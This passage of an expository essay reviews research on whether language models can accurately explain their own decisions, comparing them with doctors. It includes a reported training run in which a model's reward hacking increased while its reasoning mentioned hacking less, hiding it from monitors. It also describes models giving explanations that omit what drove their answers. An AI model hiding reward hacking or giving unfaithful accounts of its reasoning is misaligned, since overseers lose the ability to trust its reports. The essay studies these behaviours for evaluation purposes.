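With that document, a "yes" is about 50 times as likely after an insertion as without one, so it is strong evidence of an insertion. A "no" is weak evidence against one, because the model says "no" about 60% of the time when there was an insertion. By contrast, the Plymouth general practitioners' denials were more trustworthy than their claims.

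Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the states at each of the model's 64 layers into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. After an insertion, the probability of a "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last few. Much of the information about the model's earlier states was present almost until the end of the calculation but didn't reach the answer, so the default result could easily have led researchers to conclude that the model had no such information.

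Other results make it hard to say how the model was detecting the insertion:

- A vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, worked better than an accurate description of the insertion. Accuracy (the average of the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, so that guessing scores 50%) was 68% with no document at all and 84% with meaningless filler text.
- A false description worked about as well as the true one. In some trials the prompt claimed that researchers had retrained the model towards a concept, so the model apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.
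- The explanatory document had the reverse effect on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Its accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Some of the effect may also come from the model becoming less certain in general. Inserting a concept barely changed its answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, the answers to confusing questions shifted more than the answers about the insertion did. But uncertainty can't explain how the model picked the right concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, though it never identified "cats" or "bread".

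Both papers used concepts that researchers had artificially inserted into the model, often at a strength chosen to make them noticeable. A colleague's note about a scan enters the model as ordinary input with the rest of the case, and nothing sets it apart. Detecting an inserted concept may be much easier than identifying which of thirty ordinary facts made the difference to a decision.

### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

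A model that can consult its own states might still explain itself no better than an outsider would. The idea of privileged access implies that it should do better. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this by training several models to explain the same target, Llama-3.1-8B. They used existing analysis tools to work out the correct answers to three kinds of question about it:

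- what sort of text activates a given pattern in its states
- how its answer changes when researchers replace some of its states with those from another question
- how its answer changes when they remove part of the question, such as a hint

The last of these is close to what a medical examiner needs to know. Asking whether the colleague's note mattered means asking how the recommendation would change without it.

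Li and colleagues report signs of privileged access on all three, and describe the first in most detail. One score shows how well a model's descriptions matched reference descriptions of the target's patterns. The other shows how well its descriptions predicted when complete internal states, a harder kind of material that was not in the training, would be active. Both are out of 100:

| Model trained to explain Llama-3.1-8B | Match with reference descriptions | Prediction for complete states |
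| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative (better of two versions) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target beat the unrelated model and, on complete states, the much larger one, but its close relatives did about as well. The advantage seems to come from having internal states similar to the target's, and Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more closely they resembled the target. This is still useful, but "privileged" is a slightly misleading word for an advantage that a model shares with its predecessor.

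The models also needed training to do this. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 40.1 on matching the reference descriptions, even when Li and colleagues kept the best of five attempts. The researchers fed the pattern in question directly into the explaining model, so none of the models had to find it among the stored states of an earlier conversation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November review of interpretability research, reports these results along with several negative ones. Song and colleagues asked models to estimate their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and the models did no better than when estimating another model's. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading a model's internal states, but these agents predicted the model's behaviour in altered situations no better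 than agents that had only the transcript. Another group showed that a system can do well on standard tests of such tools without access to the states it is supposed to describe.

Some of these results concern outside tools and provide little evidence about self-report, but they suggest that internal states may often add less information to a transcript than one would hope. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. They recommend using a model's account of itself as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. They also say that such an account can't establish that a hidden motive is absent, which is consistent with the insertion experiments, where a "no" was weak evidence.

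### Asking a model for its decision weights

The studies of inserted concepts provide little evidence about whether a model can report its reasons. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a set of preferences and then asked the models to describe those preferences. This is much closer to what the Plymouth researchers did with general practitioners.

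They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for instance, was always choosing between condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + w₃ × a₃ + w₄ × a₄ + w₅ × a₅

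Here each a is the rescaled value of an attribute and each w is its weight. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The training material never included the weights.

Next they had the models make 5,000 new choices and used regression to estimate the weights behind them. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. Finally, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute when choosing as Macbeth, ten times per decision-maker, and averaged the replies. They compared the answers with the weights that the model was actually using:

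| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The row for the original models helps show whether the trained models were guessing. If the trained models had been relying on common sense about what people want in a condo, the original models should have done just as well, but they did worse.

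For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The models therefore got better at describing preferences whose weights they had not been shown.

The improvement extended to preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. Plunkett and colleagues asked the models to choose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, using their existing assumptions about each character. Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is somewhat weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's ordinary assumptions about what people want are probably close to common sense. A model could describe them fairly well by guessing what most people would say, and the training might have improved the guesses.

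The models made choices and reported weights in separate conversations. This strengthens the design because they couldn't infer the weights from their choices, but it also means they had no stored states from those choices to consult. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can accurately report its standing policy, not whether it can recall a decision. Similarly, an examiner might ask a doctor how much family history counts before showing the doctor any patients. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to test human experts in this way. The models' reports evidently don't have to depend on remembering a decision.

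A hospital could use an accurate account of a model's policy to predict how it will treat the next hundred patients. But an investigator could not rely on that account to learn why the model missed one particular clot, because the model may have departed from its policy in that case.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open why the models' reports were accurate. The models may have introspected, or learning to choose as Macbeth may have taught them, as a side effect, to describe Macbeth's preferences without introspecting. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants correct answers, as long as the side effect is dependable. It matters more for other kinds of decisions, because a side effect of one kind of training might not appear after another.

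### Why the models' scores can't be ranked against the doctors'

The design resembles that of the study of cholesterol prescribing, which also compared reported weights with weights estimated by regression. Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models come close to the best figure they know of for people, about 0.80, from the study of rental homes by Morris and colleagues. These comparisons may not be enough to conclude that models can report their own reasons better than doctors can, or nearly as well as the people in the rental study.

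The main obstacle is that when weights are randomly positive or negative, a model's reports can correlate highly with them even if they capture only the direction of each preference. Suppose a model reported 1 for every attribute with a positive weight and −1 for every attribute with a negative weight. If the true weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, the correlation would be 0.87. If only 81% of the directions were right, it would still be about 0.54.

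We don't know that GPT-4o was doing this. But the general practitioners' clearest mistakes, such as the one about family history, were about size, not direction. A test scored mostly on direction would also have made them look more accurate than they were.

The tasks also differed in other ways that probably favoured the models. The models had to track five attributes, while the doctors had 13, and the researchers averaged ten reports from each model but interviewed each doctor once. The models had just learned their preferences from consistent examples, whereas the doctors had developed theirs over years of somewhat inconsistent practice. And because the weights were arbitrary, the models had no professional standard to recite. A medical model is more like the doctors in this respect, since its training text is full of good reasons for ordering scans. Nobody has yet shown that a model can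 report its weights accurately when a respectable but false answer is readily available.

On the other hand, the doctors had just finished their 130 decisions when the interviewer asked about them, while the models had no decisions in their context. The comparison with people choosing homes has another problem, because Morris and colleagues averaged accuracy across individuals, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled 500 attributes from 100 kinds of choice.

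### Training models to give faithful explanations

If accuracy about weights improves with practice, explanations of single answers might too. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested this on small Tulu-2 models with simple tasks, such as deciding whether a message is positive or negative. They blanked out each message's words one at a time to find the word that most affected the model's answer, which in "I hate waking up early" might be "hate". They then trained the model to name that word when asked, in the same conversation, what had mattered most.

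To score an explanation, Doi and colleagues removed the named word and checked in a separate session whether the answer changed. After training, the proportion of the larger model's one-word explanations that passed on this task rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. The trained model did rather well, since removing even the words that the researchers had selected as most influential changed the answer only about 30% of the time. A message, like a medical case, can contain redundant clues, so removing one word may not change the answer.

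Doi and colleagues also asked the models to rewrite a message so that their answer would change. The larger model succeeded 30.3% of the time before training and 59.5% after, though it got worse at rewriting on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Training on one style of explanation improved the others, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than a format. Training on the correct answers to the tasks mostly failed to improve the models' explanations and sometimes made them worse.

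*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* separates two skills that an examiner could easily confuse. The researchers inserted a factor into each question, which could be a single word, such as "secretly" in a story about someone staying late at the office. They first trained two small models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether the inserted factor had made a difference. The correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen3-8B.

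But when the researchers asked the same models to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the words they could now identify as influential, and often wrote that such a word had no effect. Answering a yes-or-no question and writing an explanation may be separate habits, and the training may have changed only the first. The models' explanations are therefore not necessarily a sign of concealment, as they would seem to be if a doctor gave them.

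To change the other habit, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many explanations and training makes the rewarded kinds more likely. They rewarded explanations that mentioned the inserted word when it had changed the answer, or left it out when it hadn't. The correlation between the word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The models wrote these explanations in a new context containing the question and the answer, so this was the fresh-copy way of asking. However, a copy given nearly the same text can rebuild much the same states.

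It is less clear how far the skill carries over to other influences. After training only on inserted words, Llama3.1-8B became slightly better at reporting the influence of a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", with a correlation of 0.18, but Qwen3-8B did not. A hospital that trained a model to disclose the influence of a colleague's opinion couldn't assume the model would also disclose the influence of the patient's name.

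The scores may also be somewhat too high. The researchers identified the influential words only once, before the training, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the model's decisions drifting towards those old labels. They didn't measure that drift.

### When training teaches a model to leave things out

Rewarding or penalising what a model writes about its reasons can also make disclosure worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the example of a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked for signs of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting how its work is graded instead of doing the task properly.

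During training, solutions with the characteristics of reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure caused the decline. The run was not connected to any released model, and the count of hacks relied on indirect signs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. But a decline is unsurprising if the training discouraged admissions of hacking, because a model can leave them out.

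In the faithfulness training, the researchers changed the question and checked whether the answer changed, so a model was penalized for failing to mention a word that had influenced its answer. Google's run instead put pressure on the text of the reasoning itself, so training could reward a model for leaving out an influence.

Developers of medical models who ask clinicians to rate the models' explanations could end up closer to Google's situation. Barez and colleagues warn that rewarding models for helpful replies can encourage convincing but invented explanations. A clinician would probably rate "the Wells score was 6" higher than "the notes said that a senior colleague wanted a scan". A model trained on enough of those ratings would learn to cite the score even when the colleague's note had changed its answer.

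## Testing an explanation with what-if questions and repeat runs

A model that has learned to cite the Wells score regardless of what drove its answer may still order scans largely in line with the score. Its explanation would then be wrong about how it reached a given answer but would correctly predict what it does with the next patient. This possibility conflicts with the last premise of the argument against comparing models with clinicians, which is that an account is no evidence about reasoning if it does not describe how the decision was made.

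A doctor's answer to a what-if question is another claim that can't be tested directly, because the doctor can't go back to the same night and see the same woman with a normal pulse and no operation. Researchers can show doctors imaginary patients, as the Plymouth group did, but a doctor who has just explained the Wells score will probably have it in mind when assessing the next patient.

With a language model, the examiner can present the altered case in a new conversation that doesn't include the first answer and see which test the model recommends. The examiner can also ask the model the what-if question before running the altered case, then check whether its reply was right.

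### Checking a model's answer to a what-if question

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way. In one task, a model predicted whether a patient had heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers then asked it to change the patient's details so that it would have predicted the opposite, and gave it the altered patient in a new conversation. The other two tasks were about people's incomes and house prices. Each task used so few facts that the researchers could give the model every combination (1,936 patients for heart disease) and find the smallest change that would actually have reversed each answer.

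The models' first altered cases usually reversed their predictions (97% did on the income task), but many of the changes were far bigger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its proposals were the largest house the task allowed. Similarly, a doctor could say that they would have skipped the scan if the patient had been twenty and perfectly well. That is no doubt true, but the examiner wouldn't learn from it what mattered in the decision.

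When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, success on the income task fell to 36%, mostly because the models' changes were now too small. The wording of the task doesn't seem to be the reason, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings the researchers tried. They also read 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It often wrote as though some other system were making the prediction. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

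*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) has somewhat more encouraging results. Ten openly available models edited film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The 2025 study found no clear link with ability, but its smallest model was 27 times the size of the smallest one here. Classifications of film reviews are probably also easier to reverse, since changing "terrible" to "great" goes well beyond the change needed.

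They found that when the model had to name its reasons before editing, its edits were smaller and closer to the words that human annotators had marked as important, but less likely to change its answer. An examiner who asks "why?" before "what would have changed your mind?" may therefore get a reply that sounds more reasonable but is less accurate.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the next answer

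An explanation might still help somebody else to predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven sets of data: heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes, bank marketing, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. For each pair, the procedure went like this:

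1. The model under test reads a case, such as a man in his forties with chest pain, answers a question with two possible answers (does he have heart disease?) and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second case that is nearly the same. In the six sets of records, it is another record from the same data that differs in one or two facts.
3. A different model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the second case. It guesses how the model under test will answer the second case.
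4. The predictor guesses again after reading the explanation as well.
5. The model under test answers the second case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The simulatability gain is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy that comes from reading the explanation. A predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

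normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30. The explanations removed a net 30% of the predictor's mistakes. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made the predictions worse.

The normalised gains, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11% for the smallest model to 37%. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to about 82%, a normalised gain of 35%. Explanations helped most with diabetes (43%) and least with the driving dilemmas (6%), where several models' explanations made the predictions worse.

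The models were right about heart disease only 48% to 61% of the time. But the predictor's task was to anticipate the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and a hospital would most want to anticipate the wrong ones.

For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for the user gave larger gains than the reasoning traces. The traces were about five times as long, which may have made the important facts harder to find. So an examiner who sees only the explanation is not obviously worse off than one who reads the trace.

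### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gains for the best three models in each family were:

| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
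| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

These figures are strong evidence that an inaccurate account can still be evidence about a model's reasoning, at least if "reasoning" includes the criteria the model generally applies. Claude can't report how GPT-5.2 reached its answer, yet reading Claude's explanation helped predictors foresee GPT-5.2's next answer nearly as much as reading GPT-5.2's own explanation did. Presumably both models learned from similar text which facts matter, so one model's explanation roughly describes how the other usually decides.

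Between 88% and 95% of the gain was available from a model that had no part in the decision, so the result gives only limited support to the idea that models know themselves. Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points to privileged access. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in *Would this change your answer?*, where they trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

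In some cases, though, it clearly matters whose explanation the predictor reads. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new sales employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on how recently she had joined, and Claude's on her low salary and junior post for her age and education. In the second case, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' second answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

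Some of the gain may have little to do with the explanations' claims about particular facts. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change too often. When the model gave the same answer to both cases, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With an explanation, this fell to 12% to 20%. Any confident explanation might have some of this effect, just by making the first answer look settled.

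### Explanations that misled every predictor

An average gain can hide some bad failures. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. Across the ten models with reported figures, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations met this definition, and the two smallest models had the highest rates. The term is slightly too strong, because the count includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

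In one such case, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it drives straight on, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women with the same occupations who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to drive straight on, explaining that a car should not actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve. A reader who had taken the principle seriously would have predicted that they would drive straight on again.

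This looks like a preference for saving women that neither explanation mentioned. But each model answered each version only once, and the researchers picked the example because it was striking. If a model treats the two outcomes as equally bad, its choice may be almost random. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily, and Mayne and colleagues point out that their method can't test such a claim. Testing it would require asking the same question many times.

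In the income task, misleading explanations were no more common when the altered fact was a person's race, sex or age. In the breast cancer task, they were 1.8 times as common when the altered fact was whether the patient had received radiation therapy. A doctor might well mention radiation therapy without prompting, so the problem seems to be describing ordinary reasons badly more than hiding embarrassing ones.

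### Readers, predictors and yes-or-no questions

The predictors in that study were language models, and people seem to benefit much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. An examiner who reacted the same way would leave the interview much more confident about predicting the model's behaviour but only slightly better at it.

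The effect of explanations also depended on the choice of altered questions. Explanations improved the volunteers' accuracy by 6 percentage points when the new question added background facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the new question. Language models making the same kind of prediction gained far more, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. But they matched the volunteers' guesses only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human readers.

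Another weakness of model predictors is that they can often work out the answer without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how small classifiers would label texts, for example by the emotion in a comment. On several sets of texts, the predictors were right more than 70% of the time when given only the task and the label names, and explanations added little. Explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

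Mayne and colleagues subtract the predictor's accuracy without an explanation from its accuracy with one, which removes the credit it gets for solving the task itself. But if the gain is small, the explanation may have been uninformative or the predictor may not have used it. Instructing the predictor to predict the other model's answer, and not to give its own, may not fix this. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which applies the measure to multiple-choice questions, uses such an instruction, but Poché and colleagues found that a similar one generally made predictions worse.

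Mayne and colleagues' results also come mostly from tidy tables of 8 to 13 facts and questions with two possible answers. A clinician's notes are longer and messier, and an open question such as "What would you do next?" has many reasonable answers. Gains fell as the second case became less like the first, so an explanation that predicts what a model does with a nearly identical patient may be little help in predicting what it does with a more different one. When the researchers tried the method on short stories written to test for social bias, the gains for two models were only 9% and 3%.

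*From Plausible to Actionable* recommends also judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. In medicine, researchers could compare doctors who see a model's explanations with doctors who see only its answers, and count how often each group wrongly overrules the model. The paper would keep tests of faithfulness too, because it holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strict for predicting a model's average behaviour, since borrowed explanations did nearly as well. But it seems right for a single patient, because even if explanations help on average, the one for that patient may be among the 5% to 15% that mislead everyone.

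### The suspected clot as a repeat-run test

An examiner with access to the model can run the altered case instead of relying on a predictor. Karvonen and colleagues did this with real requests that people had sent to chatbots. They asked one model, Gemma 3 27B, to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The misleading names were evidently a major cause of the mistake.

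The same method works for the woman with the suspected clot. The model has recommended a scan and given as its reason a Wells score of 6, which is above the cut-off of 4. The examiner would proceed as follows:

1. Add a line to the notes saying that the team considers a clot the likeliest diagnosis. This fixes the 3 points that depend on judgement.
2. Write an altered version with a normal pulse and no operation, and leave everything else alone. The score is now 3.
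3. Before running anything, write down what the stated reason predicts, which is a scan in the original case and a D-dimer in the altered one.
4. Run each version 20 times, each time in a new conversation, with the same question and settings.
5. Count the scans.

If the model orders a scan in 19 of the 20 original runs and 2 of the 20 altered ones, the result supports the stated reason. If the counts are 19 and 18, the model would have ordered the scan anyway, and the stated reason is doubtful. Counts of 11 and 9 would suggest that the model had no firm policy. Its first recommendation could easily have gone the other way, so a confident explanation for it would be misleading whatever facts the model cited.

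Counts of 19 and 2 still don't show that the model follows the score, because it might be reacting to the operation alone. The score makes a more distinctive prediction, which is that removing only one of the two facts leaves 4.5 points and therefore still means a scan. Two more versions of the case test this. The table gives invented counts of scans in 20 runs for three models that all cite the Wells score:

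| Version of the case | Wells score | Model that follows the score | Model that reacts to the operation | Model that scans regardless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast pulse, recent operation | 6 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Normal pulse, recent operation | 4.5 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Fast pulse, no operation | 4.5 | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| Normal pulse, no operation | 3 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

Only the third row shows a difference between the model that follows the score and the one that reacts to the operation. Both might give the same explanation, word for word.

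A stated reason also implies that other facts made no difference. The examiner can test this by taking the version with a score of 3 and adding the line about a senior colleague who wants a scan. If the number of scans rises from 2 to 16, the Wells score was at most part of the reason.

Even the model whose answers match the score in every row may have learned to produce them without adding up points. The difference matters only to someone investigating how it reached a particular answer.

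### What can spoil a repeat-run test

Twenty runs leave a good deal to chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of scans in the two versions, the difference between them has a margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/20 + p₂(1 − p₂)/20)

For counts of 19 and 2, the difference is 85 percentage points, give or take 16, which is clear enough. For 19 and 11, it is 40 points, give or take 24, so the altered facts probably matter, but it is hard to say how much. For 11 and 9, it is 10 points, give or take 31, so the altered facts might have a sizeable effect or none. Karvonen and colleagues counted a behaviour as changed if its rate moved by at least 50 points and as unchanged if it moved by at most 15, and left out everything in between.

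Random variation in a model's answers also limits how well any explanation can predict them. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to each question would achieve a normalised gain of 78%, because the model sometimes gives a different answer. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had causes other than random variation.

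*From Plausible to Actionable* warns that even a missing comma can change a model's answer. To check for this, the examiner can reword a sentence without changing its meaning and run that version 20 times too. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their experiments from a short description of each edit, which allowed the wording to vary, and about 90% of the results held up.

The test applies only to the version of the model that the examiner ran. Companies update their models, sometimes without changing the name, and a model that followed the Wells score in March may not do so in June. If the company has withdrawn the version that advised on the patient, the examiner can't run the case on it again, and so loses the main advantage over someone interviewing a doctor.

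The rerun must also include all the input the model received the first time. A hospital's software may send the model material the clinician never sees, including standing instructions, earlier messages and extracts from the patient's record. An examiner who pastes in only the clinical notes is testing a different decision. If the original case no longer produces the original answer, some of the input may be missing.

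Changing one fact at a time can miss facts that interact, such as the pulse and the operation. Changing several together can hide which one changed the answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, but changed its answer when she was Black and divorced. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, and either or both could have caused the change.

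Some combinations are impossible, and a model's answer about an impossible patient is little evidence of how it handles real ones. When Mayne and colleagues altered breast cancer records one concept at a time, as Matton and colleagues had done with exam questions, they got a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

Testing every combination of facts soon becomes impractical. Ten facts that can each be present or absent make 1,024 versions of a case, and running each one 20 times would take 20,480 runs. The examiner therefore has to choose which versions to run. The model's stated reason is a sensible place to start, whether or not it is true.

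## What has been learned from questioning AI systems about cases

Repeat runs can check a model's stated reason, but many tests of medical models never ask for a reason. Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, complain that most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure what a model decides and largely neglect why. Some studies do grade a model's reasoning, usually as if a trainee had written it. Some of the most useful evidence about decisions that systems made on real tasks comes from outside medicine, in the incident reports that AI developers published in 2026.

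### An oral examination in which the model asks the questions

The examination that sounds most like an interview is VivaBench, which Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, modelled on the medical viva. It goes like this:

1. The model reads a short opening description of a patient.
2. It asks for details of the patient's history and physical examination, and a program playing the examiner looks them up and replies.
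3. It gives a provisional diagnosis and states how confident it is.
4. It orders blood tests and scans, and the program reports the results.
5. It gives a final diagnosis, again with its confidence, and the examination ends.

Chart-stimulated recall would start after step 5. In VivaBench, the model requests information, but nobody asks it why it ordered a test or dropped a diagnosis. VivaBench scores the model on accurate diagnoses, well-placed confidence and relevant requests.

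Chiu and colleagues built the test from 990 published case reports that physicians had checked (the paper's abstract gives 1,152 cases). For comparison, they also gave each model the complete case at once. The table shows how often the model's first choice was exactly right:

| Model | Provisional diagnosis | Final diagnosis | With the complete case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% |
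| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta | 10% | 16% | 60% |

Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models had the medical knowledge but were bad at gathering the information they needed. This is plausible, because DeepSeek-R1 asked an average of only two questions about history and examination before giving a diagnosis. Another model sorted the failures by cause, and the most common were unsuitable hypotheses (348 cases) and settling on a diagnosis too early (291).

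Part of the gap may come from the set-up, though. If the original report didn't mention a scan, the program replied that the scan was not available, so a sensible request could yield nothing. The models may also have been trained on these published cases, as Chiu and colleagues acknowledge in passing, and that would probably help them most when they could see the whole case. Newer models might well do better.

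VivaBench tests how a model works up a patient, so a model could get full marks and then give a completely false account of how it reached the diagnosis.

ER-Reason comes slightly closer to testing the reasons behind a decision. It includes 194 cases that emergency physicians wrote from real patients' notes. The model sees several candidate diagnoses and then a new finding, and rates how the finding changes the likelihood of each diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For the woman with the suspected clot, the model should rate the clot −2 after a clear CT scan. Two emergency physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so a model that disagrees with the reference answer isn't necessarily wrong.

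Mehandru and colleagues also check whether the model's ratings fit its ranking of the diagnoses. A model contradicts itself if it rates the clear scan −2 and then moves the clot up its list. A human examiner could usefully copy this check, but it only compares two things the model wrote, and a model can be consistent about reasons that had no effect on its decision.

### Physicians grading a model's written reasoning

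In several studies, physicians scored a model's reasoning with R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for the notes doctors write when they admit a patient. The scale awards points for summarising the case, listing possible diagnoses in order, explaining the leading diagnosis and explaining the alternatives.

The best-known early study is *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), which set GPT-4 against attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) and residents. It used 20 virtual patients from a teaching programme. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, then gave the same cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. Each case had four stages, from the patient's arrival to the test results, which makes 80 pieces of writing for the model:

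| Writer | Perfect R-IDEA scores |
| --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 (98%) |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Residents | 16 of 72 (22%) |

The two physicians who marked o1-preview's work agreed on 79 of the 80 scores, far better agreement than among the reviewers of real charts in Quebec. But they marked only that model's work, and the other three rows come from the earlier study. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked the model for a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification. R-IDEA gives marks for more or less the same things.

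Attending physicians in the table earned perfect scores about a third of the time, not much more often than residents. Brief notes seem a likelier explanation than poor reasoning. Experienced doctors, unlike language models, have reason to be brief, and they may lose marks for steps they didn't bother to write down or, as Ericsson and Simon's theory suggests, never consciously took.

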